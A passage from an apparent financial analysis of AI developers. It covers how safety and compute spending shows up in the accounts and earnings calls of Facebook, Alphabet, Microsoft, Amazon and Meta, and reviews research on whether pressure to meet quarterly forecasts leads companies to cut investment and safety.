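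Even so, this is the only one of the four substitutes that appears in audited accounts. The $530 million was about 4% of the $12.7 billion that SpaceX's AI business spent on capital projects in 2025. A company looking only at those numbers might decide that paying claims is cheaper than slowing down.

### Facebook's warning to investors

On Facebook's earnings call on 1 November 2017, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that he had ordered so much spending on security that "it will significantly impact our profitability going forward". Facebook's lawyer was testifying to Congress that day about Russian interference in the 2016 election. The company planned to double the number of people working on safety and security from 10,000 to 20,000 by the end of 2018. It forecast that total expenses would grow by 45% to 60% in 2018, but this also covered data centres, video and virtual reality.

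Facebook did what it had forecast. Its expenses rose by 51% in 2018, and its operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs, fell from 50% to 45%. Its warning was specific and committed the company to spending money, and investors could check it within 14 months.

Facebook later published totals for its safety spending, but not in its financial statements. In early 2019 Zuckerberg said the company would spend more than $3.7 billion on safety and security that year. In September 2021, about a week after the *Wall Street Journal* began a series on Facebook's internal research into the harm its products did, the company said it had spent more than $13 billion since 2016. Soon afterwards it said it would spend over $5 billion in 2021 alone. Facebook never defined in detail what the totals included, so outsiders could not tell how much went to fighting fake accounts, content reviewers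 or ordinary computer security.

The table shows how the shares moved after three sets of results in this period.

| Results | News about costs | News about revenue | Shares next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2017 | Expenses to grow 45–60% in 2018 | Up 47% | Down 2% |
| 25 April 2018 | Forecast raised to 50–60% | Up 49% | Up 9% |
| 25 July 2018 | Forecast unchanged; margin to fall to the mid-30s over several years | Up 42%, with growth to slow sharply | Down 19% |

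The July fall wiped out about $119 billion in market value, at the time the largest one-day loss by any US company. Most of the fall probably wasn't a reaction to spending on safety.

Facebook published its results after the market closed. Revenue and daily user numbers were below analysts' forecasts, and the shares fell by somewhat less than 10% in late trading. On the call that followed, the finance chief, David Wehner, said that revenue growth would drop by high single-digit percentages in each of the next two quarters, and then that the operating margin, 44% that quarter, would fall to the mid-30s over several years. The fall in the shares passed 20% before easing slightly the next day.

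Roughly eight of the 19 points came before the margin forecast and are best attributed to revenue and users. The effects of slower growth and higher costs can't be separated in the other 11, because Wehner announced both within minutes. The earlier results suggest that growth mattered more, because investors had reacted little to two warnings about expenses while revenue was growing by nearly half.

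Costs could still have mattered a great deal. A margin that falls from 44% to 35% cuts profit by a fifth at any level of revenue, enough to explain the whole drop if investors had expected none of it. But Facebook had been telling them for nine months that expenses would rise quickly, so the news can't have been a complete surprise.

Safety accounted for only some of those costs. The $3.7 billion planned for 2019 was about 5% of that year's revenue, while the forecast fall in margin was about nine points. Even if Facebook had spent nothing on safety before, the new spending would explain little more than half of the lower margin. Safety spending therefore explains at most about six of the 11 mixed points, out of 19 in total. The true figure was probably much lower, because slower growth must explain some of the 11 and Facebook was already paying 10,000 people to work on safety and security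 in 2017. These limits are rough because prices in late trading are erratic.

Safety can reduce a company's revenue as well as add to its expenses. Wehner gave three reasons for the slowdown in revenue: exchange rates, the privacy choices Facebook was giving people, and a shift to Stories, a format that then earned less from advertising. The privacy choices reduced sales without adding to expenses, so they would not have appeared in any of Facebook's safety totals. Similarly, the main cost of Anthropic's refusal to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose is the contracts Anthropic didn't get, which companies don't record as an expense.

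## What do analysts' questions and rivals' accounts show about competition?

Companies don't record a lost contract as an expense, but on earnings calls analysts compare a company's growth with its rivals' and press executives to explain the gap. Rivals' accounts are another source of information about competition, because the large technology companies own stakes in the AI start-ups they compete with and sell them computing power.

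### What analysts ask

AI already dominated some earnings calls two years ago. AdExchanger's *Based On Its Q3 Earnings, Maybe AIphabet Should Just Change Its Name* reports that the questions on Alphabet's October 2024 call were almost all about generative AI and chips. A couple were about YouTube and advertising, although advertising brought in about three-quarters of Alphabet's revenue for the period.

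Analysts sometimes ask about rivals. On Amazon's call in July 2025, Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley said many on Wall Street thought Amazon's cloud division, AWS, was falling behind in generative AI, and asked whether AWS's growth might speed up later in the year. According to Fortune (2025), chief executive Andy Jassy wouldn't answer directly but stressed his optimism, arguing that customers would want to run AI close to the data they already kept with AWS. Amazon's shares fell about 8% the next day.

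AWS's growth sped up after Jassy's non-answer, from 17.5% a year to 20% in the next quarter and 37% by the second quarter of 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported, so the non-answer was not a sign of trouble. Jassy may not have known that growth would speed up, or he may have known and avoided a forecast that investors could hold against him.

Companies sometimes disclose more after analysts repeatedly ask about a subject. In October 2025, analysts asked Microsoft how it accounts for OpenAI's losses and how far it relies on a few AI customers (Microsoft, 2025). Three months later, Microsoft disclosed that OpenAI made up about 45% of its order backlog. The questions may have prompted this, though Microsoft would have found it hard to leave out a contract that large anyway.

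On the same January 2026 call, Keith Weiss of Morgan Stanley said that Microsoft's capital expenditure was growing faster than investors had expected, while Azure, its cloud business, was growing a little more slowly than expected. Amy Hood, the finance chief, replied that Microsoft first gave new chips to its own products, such as the Copilot assistant, and to its researchers, and gave the rest to Azure's customers. She said Azure's growth would have passed 40%, instead of the reported 39%, if it had received all the chips that arrived in the previous two quarters. Microsoft's shares fell 10% the next day, a loss of about $357 billion in market value.

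Hood's answer was more useful than Jassy's because she ranked Microsoft's priorities. It also let investors see that research costs Microsoft revenue, since Azure can't rent out the chips that researchers, including safety researchers, are using that quarter.

None of these exchanges was about safety. Analysts mainly forecast earnings, and an answer about misaligned models would seldom change their forecasts for next year. Alphabet (2026) discussed AI responsibility, including misalignment and loss of control, on a separate investor call that also covered data-centre energy. The featured speakers were a vice-president for trust and safety and the global head of energy. Investors can therefore raise the subject there, but not with the chief executive and finance chief, who decide how much to spend.

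### How executives defend the spending

In July 2024, Sundar Pichai argued that investing too little was a much greater risk than investing too much. This is almost impossible to disprove, because even if the spending doesn't pay off, Alphabet can say that spending less would have been worse. Executives have since added arguments that investors can check.

| When | Company | Argument | What could test it |
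|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Alphabet | Investing too little is the greater risk | Very little |
| October 2024 | Microsoft | AI sales will soon pass $10 billion a year | Revenue |
| October 2025 | Meta | Meta must avoid underinvesting | Very little |
| July 2026 | Amazon | Customers want more than Amazon can supply | Prices and orders |
| October 2026 | Meta | The investments are paying off | Profit margins |

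In October 2024, Microsoft was already pointing to sales (Microsoft, 2024). A year later, Mark Zuckerberg was still making an argument much like Pichai's. "We want to make sure we're not underinvesting," he told analysts, according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025). Meta's shares fell 11% the next day.

By July 2026 Jassy was pointing to unmet demand. CRN's *Amazon Q2 Earnings* quotes him saying that Amazon would still not have enough capacity to meet demand in 2026, and probably not in 2027, and that the demand it already had for 2028 was "striking". Unmet demand is a stronger defence than fear of a rival, because customers waiting for capacity will eventually pay for it or go elsewhere.

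In October 2026 executives talked more about results. Pichai said that AI was driving the fastest growth in search queries in five years, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, emphasised customers who pay by usage. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that the number of Copilot customers actively using usage-based credits grew by more than 75% in a quarter, but Nadella did not give the number itself.

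Zuckerberg's claim in Meta's third-quarter results that "our investments are paying off" (Meta, 2026) is easier to check. Revenue rose 26% to $64.6 billion, above the $61 billion to $64 billion that Meta had forecast in July, according to Dolphin Research's *META (Minutes)* (2026). But costs rose 68%, and the operating margin fell from 40% to 20%. Some of this had nothing to do with AI, because Meta also paid billions in legal settlements, as Gerut (2026) notes in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*. The investments may have helped sales, but they have not yet raised profits. Eastmoney's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg hopes Muse, Meta's AI assistant, will be highly profitable within a few years.

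### The fall in AI shares

Investors have become less patient with these arguments. Alphabet's shares fell more than 10% in late trading after it reported results on 28 October (Love and Alba, 2026, *Alphabet stock drops after profit and sales fall*). *Alphabet Failed Wall Street's New AI Test. Amazon Takes It Tonight* (Phillips, 2026) describes this as the company's largest fall on record after an earnings report, and as punishment for spending on AI without proof of returns.

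The cash figures support that reading. Alphabet's capital expenditure was 121% of its operating cash flow. Rijo (2026) reports in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that the company sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes in the quarter. To meet its plan for the year, it must spend $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter, 23% to 42% more than in the third.

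Investors had other reasons to sell, however. Growth in clicks on Google's adverts slowed to 8% in the quarter, compared with 11% over the first nine months, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). Net income fell 24%, mainly because of losses on Alphabet's stakes in other companies. A share price reflects all of this news together, as Facebook's did when it fell in 2018.

The selling then spread, and on 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy with technology companies, fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters's *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) listed investors' worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data-centre construction. An index of chip companies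 lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026).

The companies have not visibly cut spending in response. Amazon reported the day after Alphabet and still planned to spend more in 2027 than in 2026, but one day is too short to revise a construction plan. The forecasts that companies give in early 2027 will be a better test. After Meta's shares fell in October 2025, it went on to plan capital expenditure for 2026 of about twice the $72 billion it spent in 2025. Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's votes, so he can ignore a falling share price more easily than other chief executives can.

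Two weeks after the Nasdaq's fall, investors made Anthropic's share sale the largest IPO on record despite its enormous commitments to suppliers, so they had not turned against AI spending in general. They seem to object to spending that outruns sales, and Anthropic's sales are growing much faster than Alphabet's. A company can satisfy investors who want proof of returns by building fewer data centres or by selling more AI sooner, so pressure to spend less is not necessarily pressure to develop AI more slowly.

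### What Microsoft's accounts reveal about OpenAI

OpenAI publishes no accounts, so Microsoft's are the best official evidence of OpenAI's finances. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after the start-up reorganised in October 2025. An investor with that much influence normally uses the *equity method*, adding its share of the company's profit or loss to its own. If OpenAI lost $10 billion, Microsoft would record a loss of about $2.7 billion before tax.

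Microsoft's *FY27 Q1*, its results for the quarter to September 2026, shows that OpenAI reduced Microsoft's net income by $3.1 billion in the same quarter of 2025. That is about $3.9 billion before tax, assuming a 21% rate. Microsoft then owned roughly a third of OpenAI, which implies that OpenAI lost around $12 billion that quarter.

In the September 2026 quarter, OpenAI added $207 million to Microsoft's net income. It would be natural to conclude that OpenAI had started to make money, but the equity method can produce a gain without any profit. Suppose, with invented figures for the start-up's net assets (what it owns minus what it owes):

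1. Microsoft owns 27% of a start-up with net assets of $50 billion, so its share is $13.5 billion.
2. New investors pay the start-up $50 billion for a tenth of its shares. Net assets rise to $100 billion, and Microsoft's stake shrinks to 24.3%.
3. Microsoft's share is now $24.3 billion. It records a gain of $10.8 billion, although the start-up has earned nothing.

Similarly, OpenAI's reorganisation added $7.6 billion to Microsoft's net income in the last quarter of 2025. The $207 million could therefore be a small share of a real profit, or a loss slightly outweighed by a gain of this kind. An investor using the equity method also usually stops recording losses once they have reduced the recorded value of its investment to zero.

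Microsoft publishes an adjusted profit that leaves out its investment in OpenAI. By that measure net income rose 18%, compared with 32% in the official accounts. About a third of the official $8.9 billion increase came from last year's OpenAI loss not recurring. The adjusted figure is also biased, because it includes what OpenAI pays Microsoft as a customer but excludes the losses that this spending helps to cause. Those payments reached $10 billion in the September 2026 quarter, according to *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026), an article that the German site dasTECHNO produced with the help of AI. If that is correct, OpenAI supplied about 11% of Microsoft's revenue.

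### Stakes in Anthropic and SpaceX

Amazon's and Alphabet's smaller stakes in Anthropic have affected their profits differently. While Anthropic was private, the two companies revalued their holdings mainly when outside investors bought shares at a new price, so the gains reflected what investors would pay for Anthropic rather than what it earned. In September 2025 Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $183 billion, about three times its valuation that March. For that quarter, Amazon reported a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion on Anthropic, and Alphabet reported a gain of $10.7 billion on all its equity holdings.

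Now that Anthropic is listed, its accounts are a far better guide to its business than its rivals' are. But its share price should also start to affect its rivals' quarterly profits, much as SpaceX's has. Fortune (2026) reported that Alphabet made a net gain of $98 billion in the second quarter of 2026, mostly on its stake in SpaceX, which listed in June. The gain equalled about four-fifths of Alphabet's revenue that quarter. In the third quarter, Alphabet lost $8.7 billion on its holdings.

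These swings can hide how a company's own business is doing. Alphabet's net income fell 24% in the third quarter while its operating income, which excludes gains and losses on the stakes, rose 30%. Without those gains and losses in either year, and assuming a 21% tax rate, net income would have risen about 26%.

Alphabet's stakes in its rivals also make it less clear who is competing with whom. If Claude takes customers from Gemini, Google's products lose revenue, but Alphabet's holding in Anthropic may gain value. Alphabet also gains if SpaceX's Grok does well. These holdings are a hedge, so Alphabet has less to fear from second place than its executives' talk of a race might suggest.

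### Buying from competitors

Anthropic also depends on its rivals for computing power. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX, its main suppliers, all sell or develop AI models of their own. Federal Trade Commission staff reported in January 2025 that partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers had required the developers to spend much of the investment on their investor's cloud. The investor then reports its own money as revenue from a customer.

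A few such customers can account for most of a supplier's growth. Microsoft's order backlog rose by about $286 billion in the year to September 2026, to $677 billion. OpenAI promised in October 2025 to buy $250 billion of Azure services, and Anthropic made a $44.9 billion commitment to Microsoft, for a total of about $295 billion. The total differs from the backlog's growth because Microsoft also signed other customers and worked through old orders during the year. Without the two developers, its backlog would hardly have grown.

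Under the terms SpaceX disclosed in May, Anthropic's payments for computing power came to $15 billion a year, more than SpaceX's AI business spent on capital projects in 2025. If SpaceX thought that computing power would soon decide which company built the best AI, it would have reason to keep its machines for Grok. It may have had more capacity than Grok could use, or it may have wanted the rent to pay for more data centres. The original 90-day exit clause also let SpaceX take the machines back, so the deal does not prove that it had given up on competing.

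### How much truth there is in "we must keep up"

Executives can defend almost any budget by saying that rivals leave them no choice. Readers can check parts of this claim against prices, contracts and market shares.

Prices and contract terms support the claim that capacity is scarce. Amazon raised its 2026 capital expenditure forecast by $20 billion because memory chips had become more expensive, and Anthropic paid significantly more for computing on short contracts than it would have on long ones. Anthropic also agreed that it could not cancel about 70% of the value of its largest deals, a term that a buyer with plenty of alternatives would have resisted. But the companies cause part of the scarcity by bidding against each other for the same parts, which raises prices for all of them. It may be too risky for any one company to stop alone, even though all of them would save money if they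 slowed down together.

Cloud market share is shifting quickly. Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% in the third quarter of 2026, to $30.7 billion, and Azure's rose 48%. A year earlier, Google Cloud's revenue was less than half of AWS's $33.0 billion. If AWS grew by 37% again in the third quarter, Google Cloud's revenue would be two-thirds of AWS's, which would be about $45 billion. Anthropic's purchases from Google probably explain some of that gain, but not most, because Anthropic spent only $12.1 billion on computing from all its suppliers in the first half of the year.

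A cloud company that stopped building would therefore lose sales to its rivals, but the loss might not be permanent. When Nowak asked his question in July 2025, many investors thought AWS had fallen behind. Within a year, its growth had more than doubled. Amazon achieved that by spending heavily, which suggests that a company can start late and still catch up if it invests enough.

The same might not be true of the models. If AI systems come to do most of the research that produces their successors, a lead of a few months could grow instead of shrinking, and a late start would hurt a company far more than it hurt AWS. Cloud revenue can't show whether this will happen, because customers rent computing power from all three companies whichever model is ahead.

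## Does pressure to meet quarterly forecasts lead companies to cut investment or safety?

AI developers face pressure from shareholders as well as rivals. Before a company reports its results, analysts publish predictions of its profit, and investors judge the results against the average, called the consensus forecast. An executive who expects to fall slightly short can close the gap by delaying a research project or putting off maintenance, though this hurts the company later. Economists call it short-termism when a company gives up long-run value to improve its near-term results. They have studied thousands of ordinary companies and largely agree that it happens, but they disagree about how much damage it does.

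### What executives admit

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed finance executives for *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (2005). They emailed a questionnaire to 3,174 members of a professional organisation and left paper copies on chairs at a New York conference. About 10% of the people they approached answered, and the replies covered 401 companies, most of them listed. The researchers also interviewed 20 executives.

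About 80% said they would cut spending on research, advertising or maintenance to meet an earnings target, and 55% would delay a new project even if that slightly reduced the company's value. One question described a project that would return 16% at a company whose capital costs 12%, so the project is worth doing. In this scenario, analysts expect earnings of $1.90 a share, and starting the project would lower this quarter's earnings by 10 cents a share.

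| Earnings per share without the project | With the project | Average probability of going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% |
| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% |
| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% |

Executives were 21 points less likely to go ahead when the project would make them miss the forecast. The 41-point gap between 59% and certainty, which people sometimes quote, overstates the effect, because 20 of those points were missing even when the company could start the project and still meet the forecast. The last row fits the theory badly, because executives were least willing to invest when the company was already 50 cents short and had no forecast left to protect. Perhaps bad results make executives wary of every new cost.

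Executives said in the interviews that missing a forecast by a single cent matters because investors assume a well-run company can always find an extra cent or two, and so suspect hidden problems at one that can't. eBay's shares fell 22% after it missed the consensus forecast for the last quarter of 2004 by one cent, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), though a fall that large probably reflected other news too. Executives worried more about their reputations and future jobs than their bonuses. One, at a research-intensive company, described a "disinvestment trigger", under which the company postponed research it considered worthwhile if earnings were heading below the range it had promised investors.

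Graham and colleagues acknowledge that people's answers to their survey may not match their actions, that some may have repeated what they learned in business school, and that those who replied may not be typical. Large companies were overrepresented. But few executives have a reason to exaggerate their willingness to waste shareholders' money.

### Just above and just below the forecast

Researchers can check these admissions against company accounts. Suppose a company has 100 million shares, analysts expect earnings of $1.00 a share, and the company is on course for 99 cents. It needs another $1 million of profit after tax, or about $1.3 million before tax at a rate of 21%. Cutting research by $1.3 million is enough, because companies must deduct most research spending from profit in the year they pay for it. To gain the same cent by cutting equipment, the company would have to cancel $6.3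 million of machines that last five years, because each machine reduces profit by only a fifth of its price each year.

If executives cut investment or safety to meet quarterly forecasts, companies that narrowly meet their forecasts should look different from those that narrowly miss.

1. Half are on course to narrowly meet the forecast and half to narrowly miss it. All 200 plan to increase research by 10%.
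2. Of the 100 about to miss, 28 cut research by 10% instead, which lifts them over the line.
3. Researchers now see 128 companies just above the forecast, whose research grew by 5.6% on average, and 72 just below it, whose research grew by 10%.

The short-termism shows up in two ways. Too many companies sit just above the forecast, and their research grew more slowly.

The example roughly matches what Terry (2023), in *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*, found in about 1,500 large US companies from 1990 to 2018. Companies were 1.8 times as likely to narrowly meet the forecast as to narrowly miss it. Research spending grew 4.4 percentage points more slowly at companies that narrowly met it than at those that narrowly missed, and the number of patents they received over the next four years grew 23% more slowly. Growth in capital expenditure did not clearly differ, as the accounting rules would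 predict. Executives had reason to meet the forecast, because those who narrowly did so earned 3.6% more and were less likely to leave in the following year.

Terry warns that the 4.4 points are not the effect of meeting a forecast. In the example, the gap between the groups is also 4.4 points, but the 28 companies that gave in cut their research growth by 20 points, so the average understates their cuts. The gap could also reflect other differences, such as companies with stronger businesses being able to cut research with less harm, so that more of them end up just above the forecast. And a company one cent short wouldn't need to cut nearly as much as those in the example. Terry measures profit against the forecast made at the start of the year, so some companies in his data may have begun much further from the target and spent months catching up.

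A company can raise its earnings per share by buying back its own shares, which spreads the profit over fewer of them. *The Real Effects of Share Repurchases* (Almeida, Fos and Kronlund, 2016) calculates what each company would have earned per share without a buyback, a figure executives can manipulate less easily than the one they finally report. Companies that would have narrowly missed the forecast without a buyback were much more likely to buy back shares than those that would have narrowly met it, and they went on to cut investment and jobs.

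### Listed and private companies

Private companies have no consensus forecast to meet, so another test is whether they invest differently from listed ones. *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2014) compared anonymous accounts of 99,040 private US companies, supplied by accounting firms, with the accounts of 4,360 listed companies from 2001 to 2011. Listed companies had median assets of $392 million, against $1.2 million for private ones, so the researchers matched companies of similar size in the same industry. The private companies invested substantially more, and their investment responded about four times as strongly to better investment opportunities.

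In industries where share prices hardly react to profits, listed and private companies responded similarly to new opportunities. The more share prices reacted, the less listed companies responded, while private companies' responses did not vary with share-price sensitivity. Short-termism would produce this pattern, but laziness among managers would not obviously do so.

Matching listed and private companies by size leaves mostly small listed companies and large private ones in the sample, so Asker and colleagues also checked listed companies of every size. They found that the largest tenth were an exception, responding substantially more to investment opportunities than the rest. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all belong to that tenth.

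*The Long and the Short of It*, which uses US corporate tax returns, reports instead that listed companies invest more than comparable private ones, particularly in research. Companies also devote more of their investment to research after they list, and less if they go private again. The two studies partly measure different things, since Asker and colleagues looked mainly at fixed assets such as buildings and machinery. But they can't both be right about investment as a whole, and the tax data cover the full range of US companies. Investors in AI developers also care more about research than about other spending.

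A company may spend more on research after it lists but get less from it. Testing whether listing is the cause is difficult because companies often list just after a breakthrough, so their next inventions would probably be less impressive even if they had stayed private (Bernstein, *IPOs and Innovation*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2012). *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) therefore compares companies that completed an IPO with companies that filed for one but withdrew. Many withdrew because the Nasdaq index fell soon after they filed, which has little to do with the quality of any one company's research.

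Andrews (2013) describes a study of nearly 2,000 technology companies that filed to go public between 1985 and 2003. In the five years after listing, the average quality of a company's patents, measured by citations from later patents, fell by about 40%. Companies that withdrew their filings showed no such fall. Inventors at newly listed companies were about 18% more likely to leave, and the quality of patents by those who stayed fell by 48%. Newly listed companies also bought more technology from outside, usually by taking over other firms.

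This is good evidence about the effects of listing but weaker evidence about quarterly forecasts, because inventors may leave after the IPO makes them rich, whatever analysts expect. Investors may also play a role, since patent quality fell much further at companies where the chief executive did not also chair the board, an arrangement that usually leaves the chief executive more exposed to shareholders. Patent citations also miss much of a modern AI developer's work, because developers keep many of their best methods secret.

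### Injuries, recalls and rushed approvals

Caskey and Ozel (2017) compared workplace injuries at companies that met the earnings forecast, or beat it by no more than two cents a share, with injuries at other companies. They used records that US workplaces sent to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal regulator, between 2002 and 2011. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* reports that they linked more than 35,000 yearly records to 868 parent companies. The median workplace at companies that met or just beat the forecast reported 4.24 injuries per 100 employees, compared with 3.69 at the other companies.

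After the researchers controlled for other differences, the injury rate was 5% to 15% higher, depending on the method, with an overall estimate of about 12%. Injuries rose most where companies had also cut discretionary spending or got more output from each worker, which is consistent with managers cutting training and supervision while rushing staff. But the researchers had to infer the safety cuts from broader spending because companies don't report safety spending separately, and outsiders studying AI developers have the same problem.

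Strong demand could also explain the pattern, since busy factories might both earn more and have more injuries. If so, injuries should be most common at companies that comfortably beat their forecasts, and Caskey and Ozel put those in the comparison group. They also found smaller effects where an injury costs the company more. Among companies that narrowly met their forecasts, injury rates were more than 6% lower at workplaces in heavily unionised industries and 4.8% lower in states where workers' compensation insurance is expensive. Rates were also lower at companies that rely on government contracts, because agencies check bidders' safety records.

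Other researchers have since looked for similar harms, as UCLA Anderson Review describes.

| Harm | Companies under pressure | Difference from other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Wage theft, such as unpaid overtime | Narrowly met or beat the forecast | Nearly 14% more likely |
| Release of toxic substances | Close to the forecast | 15% higher |
| Workplace injuries | Targeted by short sellers, who profit if a share price falls | 10% higher |

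These studies support one another, but several use the same method to identify companies under pressure. If that method picks out some other kind of company, those studies will all contain the same error.

Analysts can also make companies safer. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* (2021) reports fewer injuries at companies that more analysts follow, especially where the board is weak and few workers belong to unions. Executives at those companies were also more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls. Analysts' forecasts can tempt managers to cut corners, but analysts can discourage this if they ask about safety. They asked no safety questions on the AI developers' calls described in the previous section, so those companies may face pressure to cut corners without the scrutiny that would discourage it.

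Some of the evidence concerns debt. Interest payments leave a company with less cash, and cutting safety frees some. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) found that companies with debt one standard deviation higher relative to assets had about 5.6% more injuries the next year. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that heavily indebted companies were also more likely to recall products. Bad management may explain both the heavy borrowing and the faulty goods. These studies are most relevant to AI developers that borrow to build data centres or have promised suppliers more than they can yet pay.

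*Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2021) found that annual injury rates at the workplaces of listed companies fell by about 11% to 15% after a private equity buyout, compared with similar workplaces elsewhere, even though these buyouts usually load the company with debt. One possible explanation is that the companies no longer have to meet quarterly forecasts. Another, from UCLA Anderson Review, is that the new owners plan to sell the company again and want a clean record to show the next buyer. Private equity firms also choose which companies to take over, and may prefer those with problems they can easily fix. The result still counts against the idea that debt always makes a workplace more dangerous, and it suggests that pressure from public markets can do more harm than the debt.

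Deadlines can harm safety even without pressure from shareholders. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that approvals by government drug regulators in several countries surged in December, at the ends of months and before major holidays. Drugs approved in these rushes were later associated with significantly more hospitalisations, life-threatening reactions and deaths. The regulators had no quota to meet or share price to protect, and seem to have just wanted to finish pending work. Companies might submit different drugs at different times of year, so the timing alone doesn't prove that rushing caused the harm. But the most hurried approvals had the worst safety records, as one would expect if less careful review were the cause.

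The study separates the effect of a deadline from the effect of investors. This matters for AI because a private developer trying to finish a model's safety tests before a holiday could make the same mistake as a listed one trying to finish them before the quarter ends.

### The sceptics' case

Steven Kaplan, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, accepts that some managers cut research to meet a quarterly forecast but doubts that this matters much overall. In *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2018), he notes that critics have accused American companies of short-termism since about 1980. If they had been right, decades of underinvestment should have led to poor profits, but US corporate profits were close to record highs. Investors also paid high prices for shares relative to current profits, and venture capitalists kept funding companies that would not make a profit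 for years.

High profits don't settle the question, because weak competition could also explain them. A company can also harm its workers or neighbours without reducing its profits, and the injury and pollution studies measure that kind of harm.

Mark Roe, a professor at Harvard Law School, argues in *Missing the Target* (2022) that if short-termism were crippling the whole economy, research spending should have fallen. Instead, American companies' research has grown faster than the economy. Investment in buildings and machines did weaken, but it also weakened in countries where stock markets have much less influence over companies. Roe thinks people often blame short-termism for harm that has another cause. A polluter may be thinking about the long term and still pollute because the harm falls on other people, and it would do so even if its shareholders planned to hold their shares for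 50 years.

Roe's argument applies to AI too. If a model's failure would mostly hurt people who own no shares in the developer, patient investors wouldn't make the developer careful enough, so law, insurance or customers would have to. Caskey and Ozel's results are consistent with Roe's view, since pressure to meet forecasts did less harm where an injury was expensive for the company. They also found that forecasts matter in addition to those costs, which Roe's argument doesn't rule out.

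Share prices offer some direct evidence that investors reward research. *Corporate Research and Development Expenditures and Share Value* (Chan, Martin and Kensinger, 1990) examined 95 announcements by companies that planned to increase research spending. Share prices rose on average, even when the company's earnings were falling, but they rose for high-technology companies and fell for companies in other industries. An executive at an AI developer who expected investors to punish research would therefore probably be mistaken, at least about research that investors thought would lead to a product.

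In Terry's model, executives enjoy running big research projects and would spend too much on them without profit targets, so boards have good reason to tolerate the targets. He estimates that short-term pressure raises the average company's value by a little over 1%. But companies also learn from each other's research, so when one does less, others lose. He estimates that the pressure therefore slows US economic growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or roughly 0.25% of output over five years.

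Safety research whose benefits go mostly to the public resembles the research in Terry's model, whose benefits go partly to other companies. Even a board that cared only about the company's long-run value could rationally approve of pressure that cuts such research.

### Would reporting less often help?

If quarterly targets cause harm, one remedy is to report less often. Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam (2018), in *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia*, studied the effect of the opposite change. Between 1950 and 1970, US companies moved from annual to half-yearly and then to quarterly reports, at different times. Companies that began to report more often cut their investment considerably compared with those that did not change, and the researchers concluded that short-termism was the most likely reason.

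Some companies chose when to switch, so those that switched may have differed from the rest. The evidence is also more than 50 years old, and analysts now have many other ways to follow a company between reports, including monthly card-payment data and, for AI developers, usage statistics and public benchmarks.

Britain provides a more recent test, since it required listed companies to publish quarterly statements from 2007 to 2014. *Consequences of Mandatory Quarterly Reporting* (Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal, 2017) found no clear effect on investment or research when the requirement began or ended. Companies that began reporting quarterly did issue more forecasts of their own and attract more analysts. Fewer than 10% of companies had stopped reporting quarterly by the end of 2015, and those that stopped lost some analysts.

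Both results may be right. The British rule let companies publish a short description of the quarter instead of full accounts, so it probably put much less pressure on managers than the American reports did. The British companies' behaviour after 2014 also shows how few companies might take advantage of a similar choice in the United States.

The SEC (2026) proposed on 5 May to let companies file one half-yearly report, on a new Form 10-S, instead of three quarterly reports on Form 10-Q. This would end the requirement to report quarterly, which has been in force since 1970. Persson (2026), in *The SEC tried semiannual reporting before; here's why it went back*, notes that the SEC required half-yearly reports from 1955 until it switched to quarterly ones.

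The deadline for comments was 6 July, according to Mondaq's *Form 10-Q May Become Optional*. The SEC then had to decide whether to adopt the rule and when it would take effect. It received more than 200,000 comments, 99% of them opposed, according to Keep It Quarterly's *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026). Keep It Quarterly is a campaign that urged people to write, so the total is better evidence of how strongly opponents feel than of what investors in general think. Almazora reports that professional bodies also objected, warning that the change would raise costs for financial advisers and their clients. The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, attributed the letters to a misunderstanding. The rule was still a proposal in early October, according to Zach's *US regulators want to make corporate earnings reports less frequent, but investors have doubts* (2026). Zach,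 an accounting scholar at Ohio State University, thinks no federal proposal has ever met so much opposition.

Even if the SEC adopts its proposal to let companies report every six months instead of every quarter, little may change. In *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026), lawyers predict that many companies that choose half-yearly reports will at first keep publishing important figures every quarter. Doing so would help them keep talking to investors, raise money easily, and have regular periods when insiders may trade. An AI developer that needs new money every few months has more reason than most to do the same.

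### What carries over to AI developers

Investors have not put short-term profits first in AI. They have let several of the largest companies spend more on data centres than their businesses bring in, and Anthropic's share sale set a record despite the company's latest quarterly loss. This autumn's fall in technology shares has not visibly reduced the spending. So far, the evidence from this industry supports Kaplan and Roe more than their critics.

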